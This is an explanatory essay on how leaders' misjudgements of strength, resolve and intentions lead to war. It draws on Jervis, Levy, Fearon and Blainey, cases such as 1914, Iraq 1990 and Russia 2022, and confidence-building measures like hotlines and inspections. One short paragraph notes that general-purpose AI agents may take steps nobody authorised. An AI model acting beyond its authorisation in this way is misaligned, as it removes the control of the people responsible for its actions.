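# Misperception and miscalculation as causes of war, and how confidence-building measures address them

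## What are misperception, miscalculation and confidence-building measures?

States sometimes go to war because their leaders misjudge another state. They may think it is weaker, less willing to fight or more hostile than it is, and they may be wrong about who will come to its aid. Political scientists call the wrong belief a misperception and a decision that goes wrong because of it a miscalculation. Since the 1960s governments have tried to make such errors rarer through steps that diplomats call confidence-building measures, or CBMs. They warn each other of military exercises, exchange figures about their forces, admit inspectors, maintain direct communication lines between capitals and agree how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

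Scholars disagree about how much misjudgement matters as a cause of war. Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thought that wars and misperceptions are both too varied to allow any definitive conclusion about how they are linked. The terms "misperception" and "miscalculation" need care, because writers use them differently and errors of belief and errors of decision do not always occur together.

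### Wrong beliefs and wrong decisions

A misperception is a belief about another state's strength, resolve, intentions or likely behaviour that does not match the facts. Resolve means how much loss a state is willing to accept over what is in dispute. A miscalculation is a decision whose consequences the decision-maker misjudged, whether through misperception or through reasonable judgement based on poor information. Jervis uses the word misperception for both. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), excludes mistaken expectations about the future from misperception, though he grants that they matter in their own right. The distinction is useful because better information can correct a false belief about an army that exists today but can do much less to prevent errors in predicting an uncertain future.

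A state can misperceive another without serious harm. During the Eastern crisis of the late 1870s, Benjamin Disraeli's British government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, but the two countries did not go to war. The historian Robert Seton-Watson, whom Jervis cites, thought that the czar's telegrams to his ambassador would have reassured even the most anti-Russian Cabinet minister, had he been able to read them.

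A state can also miscalculate when its beliefs are defensible. In the spring of 1940, Adolf Hitler expected Britain to make peace, but Britain fought on. Yet the British Cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks with Germany while France was falling, and Jervis concludes that Hitler's expectation may have been less foolish than it looks in retrospect.

The 1940 case raises a problem found throughout the literature, which is whether to judge a belief by how it turned out or by how well its holder reasoned. The two tests often lead to different judgments. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or arguments than the military officials who disagreed with him. Judging a belief by its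 outcome is even harder when the belief is a probability. If a leader gives an event nine chances in ten and it doesn't happen, that alone does not show that the estimate was wrong.

Political psychologists use a separate term, overconfidence, for assigning too much certainty to one's judgements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, notes that many scholars regard overconfidence as a source of instability, while realists (who explain state behaviour mainly by power and security) typically expect officials to weigh uncertainty without bias.

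### Levy's typology

An earlier list of misperceptions, in White's book *Nobody Wanted War* (1968), had six entries: a demonised enemy, a virile self-image, a moral self-image, selective inattention, absence of empathy and military overconfidence. Levy objected that the list mixes misperceptions with their causes. Selective inattention, for instance, is a reason for misjudging another state, not a belief about that state. He reduced the list to misjudgements of capabilities and of intentions, and applied both to third states as well as to the adversary. He did not list a state's view of its own strength separately because military strength is relative, so overrating one's own army amounts to underrating the enemy's.

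Some of these errors can keep the peace. In *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of lecture notes on the causes of war, Stephen Van Evera gives the example of states that are insecure but don't know it, and so refrain from wars they might start if they knew. He adds that misperception more often raises the risk of war.

The table's paths to war follow Levy's article and a reader's page-by-page notes on it, which were published online as *Levy, Jack. "Misperception and the Causes of War"* (2021). The last column is partly inferred from the same logic.

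| Error | How it may lead to war | How it may prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating an adversary's capabilities | The state expects a quick and cheap victory, and attacks | The state overlooks its own vulnerability and does not strike out of fear |
| Overestimating an adversary's capabilities | The state builds up its arms and starts an arms race, or makes concessions that lead the adversary to doubt its will to fight | The state gives up a war that it expects to lose |
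| Overestimating an adversary's hostility | The state arms against a threat that is not there and provokes one, or strikes first | Its preparations happen to deter an adversary who is hostile, but less so than it feared |
| Underestimating an adversary's hostility or resolve | The state pushes too hard in a crisis, or neglects to prepare and to deter | Its conciliatory gestures calm an adversary who was hostile at the start |
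| Misjudging third states | The state expects the enemy's friends to stay out, or its own allies to join in, and takes risks it would otherwise avoid | The state expects outside intervention that would never have come, and holds back |

Levy and Jervis both think that states exaggerate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but the most common of these errors is probably not the most dangerous. Levy ranks the errors by how directly they produce war through miscalculation, and he puts military overconfidence at the top, together with underestimating the chance of foreign intervention and underestimating the costs of fighting. In his account, even military overconfidence is not enough to cause war, because a leader who expects an easy win must also think that the gains would justify the costs.

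Some of these errors are also easier to detect afterwards than others. War gives a rough test of what each side believed about the military balance. There is no such test for beliefs about intentions, because governments seldom leave clear and verifiable statements of what they meant to do, and many leaders have no settled plan and respond to events as they come. An observer who attributes any master plan to such a leader has misperceived him. Jervis adds that a wrong prediction may come from misreading either another state's motives or the situation it faces. Decision-makers usually blame unwelcome behaviour on the other state's motives, but he thought it worth investigating whether they misread the situation more often than the motives.

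Misjudgements about third states receive less attention than their consequences warrant. In July 1914 Germany expected Britain to remain neutral. The entry of the United States largely decided the First World War, and the entry of the Soviet Union and the United States largely decided the Second. Jervis does not conclude that states are generally too optimistic about neutrals, because leaders who were pessimistic about them may have stayed at peace, and those cases would be missing from a study of wars.

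### Accidents, inadvertence and choice

Fighting can also start or spread without any misjudgement by a leader. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It then examines whether anyone meant to cross that threshold.

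An accidental event is a military act that no leader authorised, such as a malfunction, a mistaken launch or a bomb on the wrong target. The term also covers acts that a subordinate commits on purpose. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba against Moscow's wishes. According to Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the loss convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to be allowed to continue.

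Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect its opponent to treat the act as crossing a line. The standard case is Korea in late 1950. American-led United Nations forces had expelled the North Korean army from the South and were advancing into the North. Officials considered whether this might bring China into the war, but dismissed the possibility. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, maintained that the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China's leaders found the advance unacceptable and sent in their army, and the war went on for two more years. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, Beijing had tried to signal that it intended to fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians long thought the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, triggered China's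 intervention. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was the UN forces' much earlier crossing of the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a threshold and expects to gain by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. A deliberate war is likewise one that leaders choose, and they may do so knowing the risks. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of victory at one in two and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Jervis points out that a state can rationally fight against the odds when victory would bring large gains and defeat would be little worse than the concessions needed to avoid war. But a deliberate war may also rest on a misperception, as when a leader chooses to attack because he underestimates his enemy.

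*Dangerous Thresholds* recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear statements of where the thresholds lie against inadvertent escalation, and training, rules of engagement and firm command against accidental escalation. Threats alone do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the government concerned does not know that it has a choice to make. In the older literature, Jervis uses "inadvertent" more broadly, for any war that states could have avoided without giving up their core values.

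### The security dilemma and the case for confidence-building

No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to provide its own defence. The security dilemma is the situation in which the steps a state takes to defend itself make others less secure. It can arise without anyone making a mistake. A new missile force, for example, can threaten a neighbour even if its owner wants only to deter attack and the neighbour partly believes this. Mistakes make the dilemma worse, and a spiral occurs when each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds in kind. Richard Perle, then an aide to the American senator Henry Jackson, overlooked the dilemma when he argued that the United States should build up its arms if in doubt about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that it would need the arms if the Soviet Union proved aggressive, and would otherwise only have wasted money.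 Jervis cites the argument as an example of how people with peaceful intentions fail to see that their own preparations can frighten others.

Arms control theory was founded around 1960 on the claim that adversaries can gain from cooperating, even over their armed forces. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who helped develop it, argued that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, and that sensible military policy should take account of that interest.

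A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed or unilateral step that makes a state's military conduct easier to understand or predict, without reducing its forces. Cathleen Fisher, in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, describes CBMs as modest precursors to "structural" arms control, which limits the forces themselves. Advance notice of a tank exercise, for example, informs a state's neighbours but doesn't limit what its army can do, as a treaty capping the number of tanks would. This makes CBMs easier to agree between states that distrust each other, but it also means that they leave each side's military capabilities in place.

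The boundary is not exact, since the OSCE, the European security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki talks, counts some limits on the deployment of troops and armaments in particular areas among its later measures. Some analysts also apply the term to economic, cultural and environmental projects that improve relations, and Fisher reports one critic's complaint that specialists now relabel far too many state initiatives as CBMs. The military sense is the useful one for the problem of misjudgement. Part of the confusion comes from the word "confidence", which can mean certainty about what another army is doing or trust in its government. European negotiators hoped that this certainty would in time produce trust.

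Military CBMs fall into five families:

- Information exchange: states give one another data about their forces, equipment or plans.
- Notification: a state announces an exercise or troop movement in advance, so that others do not take it for the start of an attack.
- Observation and inspection: foreign officers watch an exercise, or check from the ground or the air that it matches what the host declared.
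- Communication links: leaders or military commands keep a standing, direct connection, or hotline, through which they can explain an incident or ask about one.
- Rules of conduct: states agree how their ships, aircraft or troops will behave when they meet.

Information exchange, notification and inspection mainly affect beliefs about an adversary's capabilities and intentions. Hotlines and rules of conduct deal more with accidents and with acts that the other side might misread. None of these five measures does much to correct misjudgments about third states, and none gives a government that wants war and has judged the odds correctly a reason to stop. The OSCE concedes that CBMs cannot solve a conflict on their own, will not change the balance of power and are unlikely to affect the parties' core interests.

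Prompted by the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their navies. Fisher treats these bilateral agreements as forerunners of later CBMs, meant to stop an accident or a misread encounter from growing into a nuclear war. Progress in Europe was slower. NATO's Harmel Report of 1967 declared defence and détente compatible, and West Germany's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, together with the 1971 agreement on Berlin, settled much of the dispute over post-war borders. After these steps, 35 states adopted the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. It contained the first multilateral package of CBMs, most of them voluntary and of minor military significance. Stronger measures followed at Stockholm in 1986 and Vienna in 1990.

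Three uses of artificial intelligence bear on these problems. AI decision support analyses data or recommends actions to decision-makers, so it can shape what leaders believe about an adversary. Uncrewed weapons bring aircraft, vessels and vehicles with nobody aboard into military encounters, and autonomous ones can select and attack targets without a further human order. General-purpose AI agents use software tools to carry out long tasks on someone's behalf, and they may take steps that nobody authorised.

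## How can misjudging strength or resolve lead to war?

A state that misjudges its opponent's strength or resolve could end up with a bad bargain instead of a war, so it isn't obvious why such errors should lead to fighting. War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so if two governments could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid those losses. The political scientist James Fearon treated this as the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that most earlier explanations gave reasons why a war might look attractive to a leader, but did not show what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement that both would have preferred.

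### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A's share is x and B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what is in dispute, so a low cost means high resolve. A state that cares a great deal about the territory has a low cost even if it expects heavy casualties.

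War is worth p − cA to A on average, so A prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B prefers any settlement that gives it more than that, which means A's share must be below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer every settlement between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. These settlements form the bargaining range, and its width equals the two sides' combined costs. In Fearon's example, two people can either agree how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both gain from any split that leaves each with more than $30.

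The range exists whether A is strong or weak. A change in p moves it up or down, so a stronger state should get better terms but does not need to fight for them. This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the thing in dispute can be divided. Fearon doubted that many disputes are indivisible by nature, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He thought domestic politics was usually the reason leaders insist that a territory cannot be shared.

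### Mutual optimism

A bargaining range can exist even when neither government can find it. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A thinks its chance of winning is 0.75, so it will not accept a share below 0.65. B thinks A's chance is 0.5, so it will not let A have more than 0.6, and no settlement is acceptable to both. Yet if A's real chance is 0.6, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 would be better than war for both.

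Neither side has to be wildly confident for this to happen, and B expects no more than an even fight. The two sides see no settlement that both would accept because the gap between their estimates (0.25) is larger than the combined costs of war (0.2). If war cost each side 0.15, the same disagreement would leave room for a settlement between 0.6 and 0.65. Underestimating the costs of war therefore has the same effect as overestimating one's own army.

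The historian Geoffrey Blainey built his theory of war around leaders' contradictory expectations. After studying more than 200 years of conflict, he concluded in *The Causes of War* (1973) that usually either both sides' leaders expected to win, or one side's expected to win and the other's expected at least to avoid defeat. He attributed this optimism largely to national moods and a tendency to evade reality.

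Fearon argued that rational leaders disagree about a war's likely outcome only when they have private information, meaning that a state knows something about its own strength or resolve that its opponent does not. Two governments that reason perfectly from the same facts should reach the same estimate. His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's own army expected no better than even odds. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in north-east Asia, and it knew more about its own reformed and largely untested army than any European power except Britain did. The tsar's government made few concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it assumed that Japan would have to settle for less.

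Japan could not easily correct Russia's estimate. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and if Japan had explained how it meant to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

### A gamble under uncertainty

War can also start when both sides agree about the military balance but one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6. A's cost is 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.30, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. B will concede up to 0.65 if its cost is low and up to 0.90 if its cost is high. In the table, q is the probability that B's cost is high.

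| A's demand | Response if B's cost is 0.30 | Response if B's cost is 0.05 | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | B accepts, A gets 0.90 | B fights, war is worth 0.50 to A | 0.50 + 0.40q |

A does better on average with the larger demand once q is above 0.375. Just above that point, A demands 0.90 although it thinks the chance of war is about 62 per cent. If A's losses from fighting were higher, at 0.3, it would not make the larger demand until q reached about 0.58.

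A may judge the odds correctly, take a reasonable risk and still end up at war, which is a miscalculation without a misperception. A misperception can make war much more likely. If q is actually 0.2 but A believes it is 0.5, A will demand 0.90 and face war in four cases out of five.

The example also counts against a stronger form of Blainey's claim, that states are very unlikely to fight if they agree on their relative power. A and B agree on it completely, but A doesn't know how much B is willing to suffer.

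### Why talking does not solve the problem

If private information leads two governments to misjudge each other, they could in principle share it, but Fearon argues that states have an incentive to misrepresent what they know. This is his explanation for why German leaders in July 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

A high-cost B gains by posing as a low-cost one. If A knows that B's costs are high, it demands 0.90 and leaves B with 0.10. If A thinks they are low, it demands only 0.65 and leaves B with 0.35. Both kinds of B will therefore claim to be ready to fight, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that in this game, unless A picks its demands at random, costless statements change neither what A demands nor the risk of war.

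On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little difference in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly it backed Austria and avoided asking London directly what Britain would do. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

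A state can make its words more credible with a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive or risky if the message were false. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Such signals may lower the risk of war, but they may also raise it. Mobilisation shows resolve partly because it could lead to fighting, and a government that has staked its reputation on a threat finds it harder to accept a compromise.

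Resolve is harder to verify than strength, since inspectors can count tanks but cannot measure how much loss a government would accept. Uncertainty about strength, however, may be harder to settle through negotiation. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay derived results that hold for any bargaining procedure, whatever the order of offers and replies. When states are unsure only about each other's losses from fighting, some procedures avoid war, provided that the terms don't depend on what each side says about itself. If B's losses would be either 0.05 or 0.30, for instance, a settlement that always gave A 0.6 would satisfy both kinds of B. When states are unsure about strength and the losses from fighting are small, every procedure that leaves them free to reject the result carries some risk of war. This is because what A can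 expect from fighting depends on B's strength but not on B's losses.

### Commitment problems

Two governments may know everything about the odds of winning, the likely losses and each other's motives and still go to war. This can happen if both prefer a possible settlement to fighting but one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It arises because nobody can enforce agreements between states, and better information does not remove it.

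His main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance shifts further. Suppose that A, the rising state, would win a war against B with probability 0.4 this year and 0.7 from next year onwards. Possessing the whole territory this year is worth 1 to either state, and each later year is worth 0.9 times the year before, so permanent possession is worth 10. War would do B damage worth 2.

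If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole territory for this year, which is worth 1. From next year A will be strong enough to demand nine-tenths of the territory every year, and the tenth left to B is worth 0.9 in total. Peace is worth at most 1.9 to B, so B attacks. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, which is more than either can expect from war, but B knows that A would have reason to abandon the split next year.

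In this example B fears the terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than a later attack by A. Because B's forecast is correct, accurate data about A's growing army would only confirm its reason to attack now. Information can help when the declining state has overestimated its rival's growth. Otherwise, the remedy has to limit the shift in power or make the rising state's promises enforceable.

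A similar problem arises when the disputed territory is a source of military strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Large first-strike advantages can also make a peaceful bargain impossible to enforce.

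Commitment problems often occur together with private information. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back once it was stronger. This fear made Berlin more willing to risk war with Russia. Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's action against Serbia.

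### Should optimistic leaders learn from each other?

A dice game in Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) shows a weakness in the theory of mutual optimism. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A player who rolls a 4 seems to have the better chance of winning. But Alice knows that Bob will not agree to play with a low number. If he plays only with a 4 or more, her own 4 can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob can reason the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s, and a 5 can then at best tie too. Eventually each would play only with a 6, and neither would agree to play because they would be paying a fee for a certain tie.

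States should be able to reason this way too. If an opponent is ready to fight, either the opponent is stronger than the state thought or the state itself is weaker. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism alone cannot lead rational leaders to war. Their result holds even when leaders reason imperfectly in some ways, such as by habitually ignoring unwelcome news. It can fail if leaders start with different beliefs that are not explained by differences in information.

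The proof also assumes that war occurs only if both sides stand firm and that either can choose a negotiated settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that this allows one state to impose peace on another that would rather fight. To show the consequences, they let a state that is content with the status quo reopen talks every time its opponent rejects an offer. The contented state never has to concede anything, because its opponent can never start a war. They call this result "substantively silly", since a real opponent in that position would attack.

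In this account, optimism leads to war when a state that thinks its opponent is probably weak gambles on a small offer, and the opponent, knowing it is strong, rejects it. If either side were less optimistic, they would reach a settlement. Costly signals can also lead to war, because each side may take risky steps to reduce the other's confidence.

Fey and Ramsay argued that this kind of optimism cannot last until the eve of war, because an opponent who rejects an offer reveals that he is strong. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this is true only if an opponent must be either weak or strong. If he could also be moderately strong, a state whose lowest offer has been rejected may still reasonably think that it faces a moderately strong opponent. It will then make a second offer that a strong opponent would also reject.

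The two sides disagree partly over what "mutual optimism" means. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue that when either state can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism does not always lead to war. They define mutual optimism as both sides expecting to gain more from fighting than from a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar apply the term more broadly, to a state that makes a low offer because it is confident enough that its opponent is weak. Slantchev and Tarar have the better case on who can stop a war, because a country under attack cannot end the attack by proposing talks. The dice game is still useful because it shows that mutual optimism can last only if leaders fail to learn from their opponent's willingness to fight, or learn too late to act on it.

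### Overconfidence

Leaders seem to overlook what an opponent's refusal to back down implies about its military strength. If they took this into account, diplomatic records should show them lowering their estimates of victory when an opponent stands firm. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He suggested that the limits of human reasoning may explain disagreements about military power better than private information does.

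In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera names five conditions that make war more likely, including first-strike advantages and large shifts in relative power. He argues that only one of these, false optimism about the outcome of a war, is common today, though policymakers often imagine that the others are present. He distinguishes illusions of victory from illusions of cheap war and recommends transparency to prevent both.

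Van Evera's lecture notes describe several sources of such illusions. Leaders are slow to absorb facts that conflict with what they already believe. They also overestimate how much information they share with other governments, and so fail to notice when a message has not got through. Nations teach myths that glorify themselves and belittle their neighbours. Large organisations tend to get rid of the units that are supposed to evaluate their performance. Some armed forces have encouraged the belief that conquest is easy and war brings few losses. However, Van Evera notes that between about 1980 and 2003 American commanders were markedly less inclined to use force than the civilians they served.

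Leaders may also become optimistic about a war because they are pessimistic about the alternatives. Jervis considered a state especially likely to attack if it thinks it can win now, sees little hope in diplomacy and expects its military position to get worse. These judgements are logically separate, but he suggested that leaders who see no other way out may exaggerate their chance of victory to convince themselves. In an article quoted in American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argue that several biases work in this direction and give advocates of force an advantage in policy debates.

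Unlike the rational account, the psychological one explains how two governments can look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and why a leader may dismiss even a costly signal. It also predicts that a biased state will usually overrate itself, whereas a state that merely lacks information should underrate itself about as often as it overrates itself.

That prediction is difficult to test because governments that underrate themselves tend to make concessions, so studies of wars leave them out. The same problem affects counts of how often the state that starts a war loses it. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* adds that researchers often judge how optimistic each side was only after the war, and get it wrong.

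If leaders are too optimistic because they lack data, exchanging data can correct them, but leaders with a strong bias may explain the same data away.

### Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On the first day, its airborne troops tried to seize Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv. The next day, President Vladimir Putin publicly urged the Ukrainian army to take power from its own government. These moves suggest that he expected weak resistance and a quick political collapse. But the government stayed in Kyiv and the army fought, and by early April Russia had withdrawn its forces from around the capital. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*, which discusses Blainey's theory, calls Putin a classic example of unjustified optimism.

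Russia's leaders appear to have overrated their own army and underrated both Ukraine's army and the resolve of its population. They probably also expected less Western military aid and milder sanctions than followed. In Fearon's model, these errors amount to overestimating Russia's chance of winning, underestimating its costs of fighting, and overestimating Ukraine's costs.

Private information can explain part of this. Ukraine could not publish its defence plans, and its promise to resist was weak evidence because a government ready to give in would have promised the same. Russia also misrepresented its own position by denying that it planned to invade and by not properly explaining its build-up when Ukraine raised it under European confidence-building rules. The American government had good intelligence about the Russian plan and no wish to flatter Moscow, but it also expected Kyiv to fall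 quickly, so the military balance must have been hard to judge.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for Russia's misreading of Ukrainian society. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, and its opinion polls were public. In July 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, a belief that would have made determined resistance seem unlikely. The misreading looks more like a result of the national myths and slow learning that Van Evera describes. But the records of what Putin's advisers told him are closed, so historians have to infer his expectations from the invasion plan and his public statements.

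How far these errors caused the war is also debatable. Ukraine was moving closer to the West and its army was improving, so Putin may have believed that Russia's influence over it would only decline. Ukraine could not give a guarantee about its future alignment that Moscow would trust, and Russia could not credibly promise to stop at one set of concessions. That would be a commitment problem, which accurate intelligence would not have solved. Russia's decision to go on fighting for years after the failure at Kyiv suggests that Putin was willing to accept heavy losses, but he might not have started the war if he had foreseen them. Misjudgement better explains why Russia's plan of attack depended on a quick Ukrainian collapse than why Putin wanted to control Ukraine.

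In his updated book, Blainey counts the war in Ukraine as support for his theory. The war fits the version in which one side expects to win and the other expects at least to avoid defeat. But that version is hard to refute, because almost any government that chooses to resist must hope for something better than surrender.

### Iraq in 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, its army overran the country within about two days, but Saddam Hussein had misjudged how the United States would respond. According to the Iraqi transcript of his meeting with the American ambassador, April Glaspie, a week before the invasion, he told her that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. She told him that Washington took no position on Arab border disputes, and critics later accused her of giving him the impression that he could invade safely.

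Historians disagree about whether Saddam Hussein expected the United States to stay out when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, or expected it to respond and thought he could outlast it. A clearer warning might have deterred him if he did not know Washington's position, but he could have dismissed it as a bluff if he doubted that the United States was willing to take casualties. The United States then sent about half a million troops to the Gulf, a much costlier signal than any statement, and Iraq still did not leave Kuwait by the United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991.

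Fearon treats the American side of the war as preventive. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over the United States, which depended on oil imports, even though Iraq would not have invaded the country. In his view, Washington could predict that Iraq would use this power, whatever Washington believed about Saddam's intentions, so no Iraqi promise of restraint would have been credible.

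## How can fear of attack lead to a war that neither side wants?

Russia in 2022 and Iraq in 1990 wanted territory or control and misjudged the consequences of taking it. Fear can also cause a war between two governments that want nothing from each other except safety. This can happen slowly, as years of defensive preparations convince each government that the other is hostile. It can also happen within days, if both come to think that war is near and that whoever strikes first will suffer less.

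### The spiral and deterrence models

Robert Jervis's spiral model describes how fear of attack can slowly lead to war. Suppose states A and B are both content with what they have. A buys missiles in case B attacks, and the security dilemma leads B to buy missiles too. A's leaders know they mean no harm and assume B knows this too, so they do not recognise B's purchase as a response to their own. They conclude that B has hostile plans and arm further. B's leaders reason about A in the same way. After several rounds, each government relies on threats to prevent war and neglects compromise, even if the original quarrel was small enough to settle. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield, who thought that people vividly feel their own fear of an opponent but cannot feel the opponent's fear of them.

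The deterrence model instead assumes that B wants to expand and will attack if it thinks A is too weak or too unwilling to fight. War breaks out because A did not arm, or because its threats were not believable. A may also have encouraged B by offering compromises that B took as a sign of weakness.

The two models lead to opposite advice:

| A's policy | If B is afraid | If B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
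| Arms and threats | B feels less safe and arms in response | B is deterred |
| Reassurance and concessions | B calms down and tension falls | B expects A to give way and demands more |

Jervis linked the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, though he doubted that either war fits its model closely. Each model may be correct for a different kind of opponent. People who argue over whether to be firm or conciliatory therefore tend to disagree about what the opponent wants. Jervis criticised writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral for assuming, on little evidence, that the Soviet Union was a frightened power that accepted the status quo.

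A government that cannot tell what kind of opponent it faces needs a policy that will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. Jervis thought such a policy should combine credible threats with credible reassurance and a willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

### Telling a fearful state from an aggressive one

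Evidence can show whether a state is fearful or aggressive only if the two kinds of state would behave differently. Both might buy tanks, seek allies and make angry speeches. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, he might have wanted only to unite all Germans, or his ambitions might have been unlimited. His seizure of the Czech lands in March 1939 fitted only unlimited ambitions, and it convinced the British supporters of appeasement that they had to stop him. Jervis wondered how they would have reacted if Hitler had left the Czechs alone and turned directly to Poland, where he could again have claimed to be acting for Germans.

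The design of a state's army can also provide evidence of its intentions, if weapons for attack differ from weapons for defence. A state that only fears invasion has little need for the transport and supplies that a long advance requires. A small concession is another test, since a fearful state should relax in response and an aggressive one should ask for more. But the response may be slow or hard to interpret, because a frightened government may suspect a trick.

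A government can also ask an opponent what it wants. The United States asked Stalin soon after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler. But an aggressive leader has a strong incentive to give a reassuring answer. Secret access to an opponent's deliberations would be more convincing, and Jervis suggested that successful Soviet spying might have benefited both superpowers if it showed Moscow that American motives were defensive.

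Cooperative acts may be good evidence, but they attract less attention than crises. American leaders drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's agreement to the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, which ended the occupation of Austria, or from its withdrawal of troops from Finland. Jervis recommended that governments guard against such neglect by deciding in advance what would count against their view of an opponent and by having someone argue for the unpopular interpretation.

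### Why leaders misread the evidence

Leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe. In an experiment that Jervis cites, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards in the wrong colours, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. Britain and Norway made a similar mistake in April 1940, when they detected German ships moving towards the Norwegian coast. Both governments expected the German navy to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm it. The course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, and Germany then invaded.

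Jervis does not consider this habit irrational, because nobody can interpret ambiguous reports without some prior theory. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he fitted each piece of evidence to his beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did. The habit worsens a spiral when leaders reinterpret even friendly acts as hostile. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, for example, suspected a threatening motive behind Nikita Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s. Jervis also thought that people explain away contradictory evidence more easily when it arrives piece by piece than all at once.

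Leaders also see an opponent as more centralised and better coordinated than it is, because they know about the quarrels and blunders inside their own government but see only the results of another government's decisions. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. As a result, unauthorised behaviour made both governments more suspicious.

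Leaders with peaceful intentions often assume that those intentions are obvious to others. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis found it surprising that governments put so little effort into working out how their opponents see them. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, tried to do this in 1907 when he responded to a colleague's memorandum describing Germany as a threat. He persuaded few of his countrymen with his suggestion that, to a foreigner, the British Empire must look like a giant sprawling across the globe with gouty fingers and toes, screaming whenever anyone came near.

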